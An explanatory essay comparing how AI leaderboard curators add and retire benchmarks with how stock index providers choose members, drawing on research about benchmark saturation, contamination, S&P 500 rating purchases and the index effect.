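# Discretionary changes to AI benchmark suites and the incentives they give model developers

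## How benchmark suites and stock indexes change their members

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. GSM8K, for instance, consists of multi-step math word problems, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. MMLU tests general knowledge with multiple-choice questions. No single benchmark covers much of what a model can do, so leaderboard operators group several into a suite and combine the results into an aggregate score, in the simplest case an average. The company Hugging Face ran the Open LLM Leaderboard for models with publicly available weights, and its first version included GSM8K, MMLU, ARC Challenge (grade-school questions) and HellaSwag (common sense).

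The curators who run a leaderboard decide which benchmarks to include, when to remove one and how much each counts. These decisions can change the ranking even when no model has changed. Developers care about the ranking because a higher place can bring more users and visibility. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) builds its mathematical model of leaderboard competition on this assumption. Stock indexes are an older and far better measured version of this arrangement, in which a provider picks the companies and investors move their money to match the list. Much less is documented about whether AI developers respond to benchmark changes the way companies and traders respond to index changes.

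### Why curators replace benchmarks

Saturation is the best-measured reason for changing a suite's members. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text benchmarks in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. For each, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the standard error of that gap (roughly, how far chance alone would move it), then converted the ratio R into an index, exp(−R²). The index is near 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and near 0 when it is large. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached 0.7 or more, which the team classes as high or very high saturation.

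That count depends on a modelling choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions with its square root, so that 10,000 questions count as 100. On a test of that size where the best model scores 90% and the fifth best 87%, this raises the standard error from 0.45 points to about 4.5 and the index from practically zero to 0.64. When they repeated the calculation with full sizes, only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five bands. Most moved only to a neighbouring band, though, and the ordering from most to least saturated changed little (a correlation of 0.92), so the ordering deserves more trust than the figure of 29. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated. Having a held-out test set (tasks or answers that the curator keeps from developers) made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had one.

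Contamination is a separate problem that occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers end up in a model's training data, so the model can recall what it should have worked out. Developers can search their data for exact copies, but according to research summarized in *BAITBENCH* (2026), these searches miss paraphrased questions, and datasets derived from a benchmark can also bring its content into the training data. Some benchmarks also contain errors. In SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, OpenAI found tasks whose automatic checks reject working solutions. Of the 60 benchmarks in the saturation study, 40 had documented defects, from leaked questions to mislabelled answers.

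Even a sound benchmark can stop matching what people use AI for. Question-and-answer tests give little information about how well a model books flights or operates a command line, so curators who want to cover these tasks have to add tests for them.

None of these conditions has an agreed threshold. Akhtar and colleagues urge benchmark makers to set criteria for revising and retiring a benchmark when they design it. Without such criteria, someone has to judge when a test is no longer useful and what should replace it.

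### What index membership is worth

A stock index tracks the combined value of a list of companies. The S&P 500, for example, covers 500 large US companies. Its publisher, S&P Dow Jones Indices, estimates that $23 trillion followed the index at the end of 2025. Roughly $16 trillion was "indexed", meaning it was in products designed to replicate the index, including about $5 trillion of options and futures. The rest was in actively managed funds that measure their performance against the index.

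A fund that replicates an index has to buy a company's shares when the company joins. If the fund pays anything other than the closing price on the day of the change, its returns differ from the index's, which investors call tracking error. For SpaceX, the rocket company that went public in June 2026, one analyst calculated that funds tracking the Russell indexes needed over $4 billion of shares, and J.P. Morgan expected entry into the Nasdaq-100 to draw another $4.3 billion, according to Randewich in *SpaceX rises modestly ahead of Russell rebalance, Nasdaq entry next*. RTÉ's *SpaceX mulls Nasdaq listing after seeking early index entry, sources say* explains that membership gives a company a broader base of shareholders and makes its shares easier to trade, so executives and early investors can later sell large blocks with less damage to the price.

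### Discretionary and rule-based change

A change of members is discretionary when the curator decides its content or timing by judgement, and rule-based when anyone can work it out from published criteria and data. Changes to the S&P 500 are discretionary because, under S&P Dow Jones Indices' *S&P U.S. Indices Methodology* (2026), a committee chooses among eligible companies, with no fixed date for changes.

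The Russell indexes choose their members by rule. *Moving to a Semi-Annual Index Reconstitution Frequency* (Yoshimoto, 2025) describes the Russell 1000 as the 1,000 largest US companies and the Russell 2000 as the next 2,000. The industry calls revising these lists "reconstitution". For the second reconstitution of 2026, FTSE Russell (2026) fixed eligibility as of the close of trading on 30 October and scheduled the preliminary lists for 13 November and the changes for 11 December. An outsider who knows the criteria and the companies' market values can estimate the new list six weeks before it takes effect.

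Rules can also favour incumbents without becoming discretionary. The S&P 500 Top 50 automatically takes the 45 largest companies in the S&P 500, then fills the remaining places with existing members ranked 55th or higher, and adds newcomers only if places are left. A company that climbs to 47th can therefore miss out while a member ranked 52nd stays, but anyone can predict this from the rules.

A published rule protects against discretion only until the provider changes it. In February 2026, Nasdaq, which owns both a stock exchange and the Nasdaq-100 index, proposed cutting the wait for very large new listings to join the index from at least three months to 15 trading days (Bloomberg Law, *Nasdaq Mulls New 'Fast Entry' Rule Ahead of Big IPOs Like SpaceX*, 2026). In a Reuters report carried by RTÉ a month later, two unnamed people said that SpaceX had made early entry to the index a condition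 of listing on the exchange. SpaceX's advisers had also approached other index providers. Nasdaq adopted a fast-entry rule in May, and SpaceX joined the index on 7 July (ABC News, *SpaceX joins the Nasdaq 100, clearing way for potential investment influx*, 2026).

The provider of the S&P 500 also considered exceptions for very large companies but refused them after a public consultation. S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) concluded that size alone should not excuse a company from the tests of profitability and trading history. The Nasdaq episode is good evidence that a company will lobby over admission, but weaker evidence that lobbying worked, because Nasdaq had its own commercial reason to attract the listing and had proposed the rule before the reported condition became public.

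When a change of members is worth money, three effects are likely enough to look for. Interested parties may prepare in advance, as when traders buy a stock before it joins an index or developers train for a test before it joins a suite. They may also try to influence which members are chosen. Finally, the published number may become distorted, as when a share price rises only because funds have to buy the stock, or a model's score rises through practice that doesn't improve its performance on anything else.

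### An example with four tests

Suppose two models, A and B, compete on a suite that averages four tests with equal weights. The curator replaces the first test with a new one, and model A's developer then trains the model for the new test alone.

| Stage | Model | First place in suite | Second test | Third test | Fourth test | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original suite | A | 90 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 70 |
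| Original suite | B | 70 | 75 | 75 | 56 | 69 |
| After replacement | A | 50 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 60 |
| After replacement | B | 55 | 75 | 75 | 56 | 65.25 |
| After A trains | A | 75 | 80 | 70 | 40 | 66.25 |
| After A trains | B | 55 | 75 | 75 | 56 | 65.25 |

A's lead of one point becomes a deficit of 5.25, although neither model has changed. The result depends as much on which test the curator removes as on which one the curator adds. If the same new test had replaced the fourth one instead, A would have stayed ahead by 72.5 to 68.75. The replacement may have been justified, for example if A scored 90 because questions had leaked, but an outsider can't tell from the averages alone.

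Because each test carries a quarter of the weight, A's developer needs a little over 21 points on the new test to regain the lead, and gets 25. If the developer got them by training on the test's own questions, that would be contamination, which researchers agree is illegitimate. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, use "training on the test task" to mean training on fresh problems of the same kind and format, which they regard as acceptable or at least unavoidable. Chen and colleagues likewise hold that "benchmaxxing", the field's slang for benchmark-specific effort, need not involve cheating.

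*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) presents 1,535 training tasks and compares them all with 3,251 items from existing benchmarks, including Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. This kind of check can catch copied or closely paraphrased questions, but it is not intended to remove the advantage a model gets from practising command-line work before a command-line test, and it cannot do so.

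That advantage can be large. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models, which have not been tuned for chat or instructions. At equal training compute, models from after November 2023 beat earlier ones by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. When the researchers gave every model the same extra training on similar tasks, the lead shrank to half a point on each benchmark, too small to distinguish from zero.

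Another experiment counts against leaked questions as the main explanation. On ARC Challenge and HellaSwag, the newer models had no significant lead over older ones under the usual scoring, which takes the answer the model rates as the most likely continuation of the question. When the researchers recast the same questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models outperformed the older ones. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, whereas practice at multiple choice helps mainly in the multiple-choice format.

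The 25 points in the example are realistic, since GSM8K scores rose by about 22 points on average when the researchers tuned older models on mathematics problems. The experiment does not show whether developers start such tuning because a curator has added a test, or whether the gain is a distortion. If a curator adds a test because users need the skill, and A's training carries over to the users' own work, the leaderboard has encouraged a real improvement. A's unchanged scores on the other three tests cannot settle this, since those tests may measure other skills. A second test of the same skill, in a different format, would be more informative.

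### Where the comparison with indexes breaks down

With both stock indexes and benchmark suites, many people rely on one number, a curator controls what goes into it, and a change of members shifts benefits between parties who can anticipate the change or try to influence it. But an index provider adds one of the competitors, while a leaderboard's curator adds a test that all the competitors take. A developer therefore gains only if its model does better relative to its rivals on the new test than on the old one.

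The owner of a candidate benchmark is the closer counterpart of SpaceX, because admission to a well-known suite plausibly brings the owner attention and perhaps customers. Curators may therefore get requests from developers who want tests that suit their models and from benchmark owners who want their own tests included. A developer that publishes benchmarks has both motives.

The reward is also harder to predict for AI benchmarks than for stock indexes. Index funds have to buy an added stock, so analysts could put a dollar figure on SpaceX's entry in advance. A developer whose model tops a leaderboard may win customers or press coverage, but nobody is required to buy the model, so the strength of the incentive is partly a guess.

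Share prices also have a means of correction that benchmark scores lack. A trader who expects forced buying to push a stock too high can buy early and sell to the funds, which reduces the jump on the day the funds buy. *The Disappearing Index Effect* (Greenwood and Sammon, 2022) found that the average abnormal price movement on joining the S&P 500 had nearly disappeared by the 2010s. It partly attributes the decline to such trading, though its evidence on how far traders foresaw the changes is mixed. Nobody can sell a benchmark score short, but a rival who considers A's 66.25 inflated can publish a criticism or train for the new test as well. B would need to gain just over four points on that test to retake the lead, and the suite would then contain two inflated scores instead of one.

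Advance notice also has different effects in the two settings. FTSE Russell says its timetable helps investors "anticipate and prepare for index updates with confidence". Investors prepare by trading shares, which leaves the company unchanged, whereas developers prepare by changing the model that the test is supposed to measure. If a curator announces the next test six weeks ahead, every developer has six weeks to train for it, even if the rules leave no room for lobbying.

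## Credit-rating purchases and admission to the S&P 500

The committee that chooses the members of the S&P 500 works for S&P Dow Jones Indices, a division of S&P Global. Another division, S&P Global Ratings, sells credit ratings, which are opinions on how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The borrower normally pays for the rating, so a company that hopes to join the index may also be a customer of S&P Global. In 2020, S&P Global earned $2.2 billion in operating profit from ratings, compared with $666 million from indexes.

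In *Is Stock Index Membership for Sale?*, Li, Liu and Wei (2021) looked for a connection between buying credit ratings from S&P and being admitted to the S&P 500. They matched 773 admissions between 1980 and 2018 with records of the ratings that companies bought from S&P and from Moody's, a large competitor that has no stock index. They counted only new ratings, of a company or of one of its bonds, because a renewal costs much less.

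### How much the published criteria leave open

A company can join the S&P 500 only if it is based in the United States, is listed on a major exchange and exceeds a minimum market value. Its shares must trade often enough, and a large enough fraction of them (the "float") must be available to the public. Its earnings must be positive in the latest quarter and over the latest four quarters combined, and it must have traded for at least 12 months after its initial public offering. The committee also compares each industry's weight in the index with its weight in the wider market.

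Most of these criteria are minimums. More companies meet them than there are vacancies, and S&P publishes no formula for ranking those that qualify. The committee has even more freedom over removals. It may keep a member that no longer meets the criteria, and S&P publishes no exact rule for dropping one.

Li and colleagues tested how well the criteria predict the committee's choices. Over the whole period, the criteria explained 63% of the variation in membership and 3% of the variation in additions in a given quarter. For 2015 to 2018, the figures were 71% and 7%. For the rule-based Russell 1000, size rank alone explained 93% of the variation in membership and 75% of the variation in additions. With more accurate size rankings, both figures reached 99%.

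The paper's inference from the 3% that 97% of additions to the S&P 500 involve discretion reads too much into the statistic. In its data, about five companies joined per quarter out of roughly 3,000 outside the index. If 100 of the 3,000 met every criterion and the committee always chose five of those, the criteria would explain only about 5% of the variation in additions, even though the committee never broke them. A low figure is what one would expect even from a committee that follows the criteria, because they leave most of the choice open.

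A count of the exceptions is more direct evidence. Of the 92 companies that joined between 2015 and 2018, a third appeared to fail at least one criterion, while more than 110 others passed them all each year and stayed out. The researchers revised their data after S&P sent them comments. In conference slides from May of the following year, Li, Liu and Wei (2022) put the share that failed a criterion at 22%. Only the figure for float had changed, with the share of new members meeting that criterion rising from 78% to 98%. In the revised data, the criteria explained 60 to 80% of membership and about 20% of additions. The committee's discretion was still large, but the first estimates had exaggerated it.

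Figures for earlier decades are less reliable. The authors found that only 22% of the companies added in the 1980s met every criterion, but they judged those companies by rules from 2015 onwards, which they acknowledge could produce errors.

### Whether companies that bought ratings got in more often

For each company and quarter, Li and colleagues recorded whether the company joined the index and whether it had bought a new S&P rating in that quarter or the four before. They estimated how much a purchase raised the chance of joining, holding the published criteria constant. They also controlled for whether the company had bought a rating from either S&P or Moody's, because an expanding company may borrow more, and so need ratings, at the same time as it becomes large enough for the index. If growth alone explained the link between ratings and admission, buying a rating from Moody's should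 predict admission as well as buying one from S&P.

Buying credit ratings from S&P was associated with an increase of 0.16 percentage points in a company's chance of joining the S&P 500 in a given quarter. The average chance for a company outside the index was also 0.16%, so this is roughly a doubling. The estimate is imprecise. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the standard error in the 2022 slides, is about 0.01 to 0.31 points, or from almost no effect to nearly a tripling.

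Wei gives different figures in *Can companies buy their way into the S&P 500?*, a 2026 Free Malaysia Today article. There the chance of admission is 15.5% for non-members in general and 21.4% for those that had recently bought an S&P rating. The article does not give the period these figures cover, but they can't be quarterly chances for the companies in the working paper. The second figure is about 38% higher than the first, well short of double.

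The comparison with Moody's makes general growth an unlikely explanation, but companies that choose S&P may still differ from those that choose only Moody's. Comparing each company with itself over time partly addresses this by removing any lasting differences between companies, and the estimate stays about the same. A change in a company's circumstances could still lead it to choose S&P and also make it a more attractive member. The timing is also imprecise, because a rating bought after admission but in the same quarter would count as bought before it.

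### Purchases when a place opens

If companies buy ratings to improve their chances of admission, they should buy more when the index has a vacancy. A merger between two members creates one, and companies outside the index have little control over when mergers happen. Li and colleagues therefore compared purchases in the quarter of a merger announcement and the two quarters after it with purchases at other times.

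After such an announcement, the chance of buying an S&P rating in a given quarter rose by 0.9 percentage points among the 1,000 largest companies, relative to smaller companies. The chance of buying a Moody's rating rose by 0.4 points, which suggests that some of the increase for S&P came from ordinary borrowing. A general rise in borrowing would also bring more new business to S&P than to Moody's, because S&P is larger (49.5% of the US market in 2018, against 32.3%), but the difference in size is too small to explain the whole gap between the two increases.

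The table, from slides by Li and colleagues, groups the companies by market value and gives the estimated gain in the chance of admission from buying an S&P rating. All figures are percentage points relative to companies outside the largest 1,000.

| Rank by market value | Rise in S&P purchases after a merger | Rise in Moody's purchases after a merger | Gain in chance of admission after buying from S&P |
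|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 3.9 | 1.2 | −0.14 |
| 101–300 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.16 |
| 301–500 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.03 |
| 501–700 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.30 |
| 701–1,000 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.01 |

The authors argue that companies in the top 300 expect to join the index on merit and those below 700 have little hope of joining, so the companies in between have the most reason to buy ratings. The estimates for companies ranked 301 to 700 fit this account. Those for the top 100 are too imprecise to support or contradict it.

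The results for companies ranked 101 to 300 are harder to explain. Buying a rating from S&P was associated with the largest gain in admission for this group, yet after a merger opened a vacancy, they turned to S&P no more than to Moody's. The gain may be largest partly because large non-members already have a better chance of admission, so the same proportional advantage adds more percentage points. Even so, the companies that responded most to a vacancy were not the ones a rating seemed to help most. If companies were buying ratings to get into the index, they were probably guessing how much a rating would help.

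Companies in the top 1,000 also responded more strongly to vacancies when new members' share prices had recently jumped most on joining, as one would expect if they were buying ratings partly to gain admission.

### The rule change of 2002

On 11 July 2002, S&P announced that every company in the index had to have its headquarters in the United States. Seven foreign companies, including Unilever and Royal Dutch Petroleum, left the index eight days later. Other foreign companies listed on US exchanges could no longer join, but their need to borrow presumably changed little.

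Li and colleagues compared foreign and US companies outside the index over the year before and the year after the change. Foreign companies' purchases of S&P ratings fell by 78% relative to those of US companies, or by 46% with controls for characteristics such as size, debt and profitability. Their purchases of Moody's ratings did not change significantly. The fall was concentrated among large companies and among those from Canada and Europe, the regions where the seven companies that S&P removed were based. Before the change, these foreign companies had the most realistic hopes of admission.

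This is the study's best evidence about motive because the new rule took away an opportunity, whereas a merger creates one at a time when companies may have other reasons to borrow. In discussion slides, Grundy (2022) questioned the comparison with Moody's, arguing that if foreign companies rarely bought Moody's ratings in the first place, those purchases had little room to fall. He also argued that companies that still needed a rating to sell their bonds should have moved from S&P to Moody's. If they kept issuing bonds without doing so, they apparently hadn't needed the ratings. That would support the study's case, since a company that didn't need a rating to sell bonds may have bought it for another reason.

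### S&P's denial and the innocent explanations

S&P Global called the working paper flawed, according to BloombergQuint's *S&P 500 Membership May Be 'For Sale,' NBER Research Suggests*. In Axios' *S&P denies allegations it sells index inclusion* (2021), the company said its index and ratings businesses operate independently, under policies meant to keep them apart. David Blitzer, who led the index committee for much of the period, said he could talk to the ratings staff only if a lawyer was in the room, and that he wouldn't have known whether a company had hired S&P to rate its bonds.

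The committee also seems to have little financial reason to favor any single company. Moody's has disclosed fees of $1,500 to $2.4 million per rating. If S&P charges similar amounts, even the largest fee would be about 0.1% of its 2020 ratings profit, which is small compared with the damage it would suffer if it were proven to have sold membership. Grundy pointed out that S&P would gain nothing by rewarding a company that already bought its ratings, and he suggested testing first-time customers separately because S&P could still win their business.

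An innocent explanation is that S&P learns something useful about a company by rating it. In the January 2022 version of their paper, Li and colleagues offered three replies: the published methodology relies on public information, private information should count against a company as often as in its favour, and using private information would contradict S&P's statement that the two businesses are separate. The second reply is doubtful, because companies that expect a good assessment may be more willing to ask for one. The third does not rule out the innocent explanation, under which the committee would not be selling places but S&P's statement would be wrong.

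The second reply was that private information cannot explain the admission of some companies that failed criteria anyone could check. The later correction to the float data weakened this point but did not eliminate it.

The third reply was that companies admitted by discretion performed worse after joining. The 2021 paper classed a new member as discretionary if a better-qualified company was outside the index at the time. Over the next four years, discretionary members' profitability was 7.8% lower than that of rule-based members (a gap of about 1.0 percentage point), and their return on assets was 35.1% lower (about 1.3 points). Over three years, their shares returned 6.4 points a year less than those of rule-based members, and 3 points less than those of qualified companies that the committee had passed over.

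By May 2022, the paper had changed its definition of discretionary members to firms with a low predicted chance of entry that had also bought an S&P rating in the previous year. It still reported that these firms performed worse, but several of the differences in profitability and return on assets were only weakly significant.

The peer-reviewed version, *Credit Rating Purchases and S&P 500 Index Membership Decisions* (Li, Liu and Wei, 2026), appeared in *Management Science* in March 2026. Its abstract repeats the findings on discretion, rating purchases, vacancies and the 2002 rule, but not the claim about later deterioration. In a Free Malaysia Today article, Wei says only that they found no evidence that discretionary additions systematically outperformed the others. That would be true whether the discretionary additions did worse or the same, so the original claim should not be given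 much weight now.

The weaker finding is also less useful for ruling out the innocent explanation. The committee's stated task is to represent the market, and it could use private information for that without raising returns, although its choices should have outperformed if it was using the information to pick future winners. Grundy suggested that discretionary members might also do badly because companies that buy new ratings are usually issuing bonds, and bond issuers may later perform poorly for the same reasons as companies that have just sold new shares. Discretionary members would then do badly whether S&P was selling places or simply including more bond issuers to make the index representative.

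Grundy's study can't rule out one other explanation, that the companies the committee considers representative of large US business also tend to buy S&P ratings. The published criteria and industry weights may not capture everything the committee looks for, and nobody outside the committee knows what it discussed.

The evidence that companies bought ratings in the hope of admission is stronger than the evidence that the committee rewarded them for it. Companies bought relatively more S&P ratings when a place opened and fewer when a rule shut them out, and both changes are hard to explain unless some companies thought a purchase might help. They could have thought so even if the committee never looked at ratings, since a rating costs little compared with the possible benefit of membership. The evidence that purchases did help is a correlation with a wide margin of error, and the study has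 no document or testimony showing that the committee considered rating fees.

The companies' behaviour is the more relevant finding for an AI leaderboard. If a curator also sells testing or data to developers, developers may buy those services hoping to influence which benchmarks it chooses, even if the curator ignores the payments. This is an inference from finance, but it suggests that curators need to keep benchmark selection separate from sales and let outsiders verify that separation.

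### What regulators ask of index providers

Regulators have dealt with the same problem for financial benchmarks, which include interest rates and stock indexes used in investment products. In 2013, after banks had manipulated the interest rate Libor, the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO) issued 19 voluntary principles for organisations that produce benchmarks. Under them, a provider should publish its method in enough detail for users to understand how it arrives at the benchmark, and have procedures for using expert judgement consistently. It should also identify its conflicts of interest, keep them from influencing the benchmark and disclose those that matter to users.

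Before making a material change to its method, the provider should explain its reasons and give people time to comment. Afterwards, it should release the comments and a summary of its response, except where a commenter has asked for confidentiality.

The EU Benchmarks Regulation of 2016 turned similar standards into law. Providers must have clear rules on how and when they may use discretion, and must publish their procedure for consulting on material changes. They must also generally separate their benchmark operations from any other business that could create a conflict of interest. Since January 2026, an amendment has limited most of these duties to certain benchmarks, chiefly those the law classes as "critical" or "significant", along with some climate and commodity benchmarks. A benchmark usually counts as significant if financial products and funds worth at least €50 billion in the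 EU use it.

In April 2026, for example, S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) opened a public consultation on two proposed changes to its rules. It proposed to halve the waiting period after a public offering to six months, and to exempt very large companies from the requirement that at least 10% of their shares be in public hands. The outcome mattered to SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI, which were all preparing to go public (Veiga, 2026, *Operator of S&P 500 decides against fast-tracking 'MegaCap' IPOs*). Anyone could comment until 28 May. A week later, S&P Dow Jones Indices rejected both changes for the S&P 500 but relaxed the public-shareholding requirement for its broader market indexes.

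S&P Dow Jones Indices describes consultation as a way to protect the committee's independence and limit conflicts of interest. The committee is not bound by the responses. S&P releases them on request unless the sender has asked for confidentiality, but it removes the names of people and companies, so readers cannot tell which arguments came from a company that stood to gain.

Such consultation also applies only to changes in the criteria. When the committee picks one qualified company over another, it applies the existing method and doesn't have to consult anyone, yet Li and colleagues suspect companies of trying to influence this decision. Neither the IOSCO principles nor the EU regulation covers AI leaderboards, so their curators decide for themselves whether to publish criteria, consult on changes or disclose payments from developers.

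## Price effects and early trading when stock indexes change members

Traders, like companies, can gain from a change of index members. If they know or can guess that a stock will join an index, they can buy it and later sell it to the funds that have to own it. Their trading and the funds' purchases produce the index effect, the abnormal movement of a stock's price when it joins or leaves an index.

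### How an announced addition moves a price

S&P announces changes to the S&P 500 at around 5 p.m. in New York, after trading has closed, as Vijh and Wang (2022) explain in *Negative returns on addition to the S&P 500 index*. The changes take effect about five days later on average. Suppose a stock closes at $100 just before S&P announces that it will join the index. The next day, traders who expect index funds to buy the stock push it to $104. The funds mostly wait until the close on the effective date to avoid tracking error, and the price reaches $107 when they buy. Over the next few weeks, with the forced buying over, it falls to $103.

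The funds' investors have paid $107 for a share that soon costs $103, and much of the difference has gone to the traders. The lasting $3 rise could have come from investors learning something good about the company, or from the funds taking so many shares off the market that the remaining owners now want more for theirs.

Greenwood and Sammon express the price rise as M × D, where D is the percentage of the company's shares that index funds have to buy and M is the percentage by which the price rises for each 1% they buy. If M were constant, the index effect would have grown about 50-fold between 1990 and 2020, because funds tracking the S&P 500 bought about 0.15% of a typical new member's shares in 1990 and 7.5% in 2020.

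### The decline in the S&P 500 effect

Greenwood and Sammon reported in the *Journal of Finance* in 2025 that the average abnormal return on joining the S&P 500 fell from 7.4% in the 1990s to less than 1% between 2010 and 2020. They measured each stock's return from one trading day before the announcement to one trading day after the change took effect, then subtracted the S&P 500's return over the same days.

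Their main sample has 694 additions and 267 deletions from 1980 to 2020. It excludes companies that listed, merged or delisted within 100 days of the change, and those missing from their data on fund holdings. The table gives average abnormal returns from the accepted manuscript. The S&P MidCap 400 is the same provider's index of medium-sized companies, and the figures that separate it out start in 1995.

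| Period | All additions | Additions from outside the MidCap 400 | Moves up from the MidCap 400 | All deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 3.4% | – | – | −4.6% |
| 1990s | 7.4% | 10.2% | 6.7% | −16.1% |
| 2000s | 5.2% | 8.8% | 2.7% | −12.4% |
| 2010–2020 | 0.8% | 5.4% | −1.8% | −0.6% |

For deletions in the last period, the published abstract reports an average price effect of 0.1%, which matches the manuscript's figure for the three days around the effective date. The manuscript's figure for the full period from announcement to change is −0.6%. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. The older deletion figures depend heavily on the sample. In 1999, the average loss was 14.6% for the six deletions that passed the filters, but only 1.0% for all 41 deletions that year.

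Tesla also raised the average for recent additions. Its shares rose by over 50% between the announcement and its entry into the index in December 2020, more than a month later. Without Tesla, the 2010–2020 average would be below 0.5% instead of 0.8%. However, new members still gained 1.0% more than the index in the three days around the announcement, and this gain is statistically significant.

Other indexes show a weaker decline. Greenwood and Sammon pooled additions to the Russell 1000 and 2000, the Nasdaq-100 and S&P's indexes of medium-sized and small companies, and found that the average effect fell from 8.2% in the 2000s to 4.0% in the 2010s. Joining the S&P SmallCap 600 brought a gain of 6 to 7% in all three decades they studied.

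### Why the effect shrank

Changes in the kind of company that joins explain little of the decline. The average effect fell by 6.6 percentage points between the 1990s and 2010–2020. It still fell by 5.6 points after Greenwood and Sammon controlled for each company's size relative to the index, trading volume, volatility and analyst coverage.

Moves between related indexes matter more. When a company moves up from the MidCap 400 to the S&P 500, funds that track the MidCap 400 have to sell its shares just as S&P 500 funds have to buy them. In 2010–2020, index funds as a group therefore needed to buy only about 0.3% of such a company's shares, compared with 5.6% when a company joined from outside. The percentage of additions that came from the MidCap 400 fell from 69% in the late 1990s to 63% in 2010–2020, but the MidCap funds grew, so their sales offset more of the buying. Among deletions,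 the percentage that moved down to the MidCap 400 rose from 6% to 87%, so most companies leaving the S&P 500 are now added to an index whose funds have to buy their shares.

Companies from outside the MidCap 400 still gained 5.4% in the last period. The paper attributes the size of this gain to Tesla, but the gain is still more than 4% without Tesla. The near-zero average for all additions therefore combines a gain for companies from outside the MidCap 400 with a loss for companies from within it.

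Vijh and Wang found an even larger loss for companies moving up from the MidCap 400. These companies made up 74 of the 106 additions in their sample between 2016 and 2020, and their stocks returned 2.48% less than the market in the three days around the announcement. Sales by MidCap funds can't fully explain this, because S&P 500 funds own a larger proportion of the companies in their index than MidCap funds own of theirs. Vijh and Wang point instead to institutional investors as a whole, who owned 63.7% of the average S&P 500 company and 60.5% of the average MidCap 400 company at the end of 1999. By the end of 2020, they owned 78.9% and 86.0%, respectively. A company that moves up may now lose more institutional demand than it gains, although Vijh and Wang acknowledge that there may be other reasons for the loss.

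Early buying could also shrink the measured effect. If traders in the earlier example had guessed the addition weeks ahead and pushed the stock to $105 before the announcement, the rise to $107 would count as an index effect of only 1.9%, even though the funds still paid $107. Greenwood and Sammon found a pattern like this. From 100 trading days before the announcement to ten days after it, new members gained 17.2% in the 1990s and 19.8% in 2010–2020. The gain before the announcement rose from 9.6% to 18.7%.

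This doesn't prove that traders anticipated the additions, since a stock that has risen a lot is more likely to become large enough for the index. Greenwood and Sammon therefore give more weight to the last 20 trading days before the announcement, where the gain grew only from 1.5% to 2.4%. Forecasting is difficult because the S&P committee has much discretion. When Greenwood and Sammon ranked non-members by market value, the companies that joined in the most recent decade had an average rank of about 50, and the middle half of them could span about 40 places. They concluded that predictability played only a small part in the decline.

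That conclusion may understate early buying. Banks such as UBS publish lists of likely additions, and traders could use them to build up holdings over months. Greenwood and Sammon had no data on who held which shares, so they could only infer early trading from prices. If the measurement starts 20 days before the announcement, the average effect for 2010–2020 is 3.0% instead of 0.8%. That is still a large decline from 10.3% in the late 1990s on the same measure.

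Along with moves between indexes, the explanation they favour most is liquidity, the ease with which a large buyer can find sellers without driving up the price. M is the percentage rise in a company's share price when funds buy 1% of its shares. After they allowed for moves from the MidCap 400, M fell from 6.75 in the late 1990s to 0.37 in 2010–2020. When the measurement starts 20 days earlier, the fall is proportionally smaller but still substantial, from 9.0 to 1.3.

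Greenwood and Sammon suggest that specialisation contributed more to the disappearance of the index effect than the market-wide fall in trading costs, most of which came earlier. BlackRock, a large manager of index funds, has over 60 people in index research. Trading also became more concentrated on the effective date, which makes it easier for buyers and sellers to find each other. In an earlier draft, Greenwood and Sammon calculated that this date accounted for 15% of a stock's trading volume in the surrounding two months in the 1990s and almost 30% in the 2010s.

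In 2020, S&P 500 funds bought 7.5% of a typical new member's shares, but total institutional holdings rose by only 0.65%, so other institutions must have sold. Greenwood and Sammon infer that the sellers were mainly hedge funds, pension funds and endowments, because actively managed mutual funds bought about as much as they sold.

Sammon and Shim (2024), however, studied index funds' purchases in general in *Who Clears the Market When Passive Investors Trade?* They found that companies supply nearly one new share for every share the funds buy, mostly through stock they pay to employees. Other institutions tend to buy alongside the index funds, especially over long periods. This probably reflects the steady growth of index funds more than changes in index membership, since Greenwood and Sammon looked for large share issues around S&P 500 changes and found few.

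Liquidity is hard to distinguish from early trading. A hedge fund that sells to index funds on the effective date usually has to buy the shares first. If it bought them months earlier because it expected the addition, its purchase falls outside the measurement and its sale makes the market look more liquid. M can therefore be low even when there is a lot of early trading.

### The Russell indexes and their published ranking

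Traders can forecast changes to the Russell indexes much more reliably because membership follows a ranking by size. FTSE Russell takes the companies' market values on a date called "rank day". For the June 2026 reconstitution, FTSE Russell (2026) set rank day for 30 April, scheduled the preliminary lists for 22 May with updates to follow, and made the changes at the end of June. Anyone who ranked the companies on 30 April had about two months to trade on the result.

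The December reconstitution has a shorter timetable. FTSE Russell allowed two weeks for queries after publishing the preliminary lists and set a "lockdown" for 30 November, from which point it treats the lists as final. According to FTSE Russell, the Russell indexes went from quarterly reconstitution in 1984 to twice a year in 1987 and once a year in 1989. They returned to twice a year in 2026, following requests from investors. In explaining the change, FTSE Russell noted that trades at the annual June reconstitution had exceeded $200 billion in both 2024 and 2025.

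At the April 2026 ranking, the cutoff between the Russell 1000 and the Russell 2000 was $5.7 billion, up 24%, according to FTSE Russell (2026). Until 2007, a company that slipped from 1,000th to 1,001st changed index. Since then, FTSE Russell has used bands around the cutoff to reduce turnover. An existing member changes index only if the companies between it and the cutoff make up more than 2.5% of the total value of the Russell 3000E, a broader list of US stocks. In June 2026, the bands kept 97 companies in the Russell 2000 that were large enough for the Russell 1000, according to Channelchek's *Russell Reconstitution 2026 Takes Effect* (2026). A forecaster therefore needs both the ranking and the list of current members, which are public.

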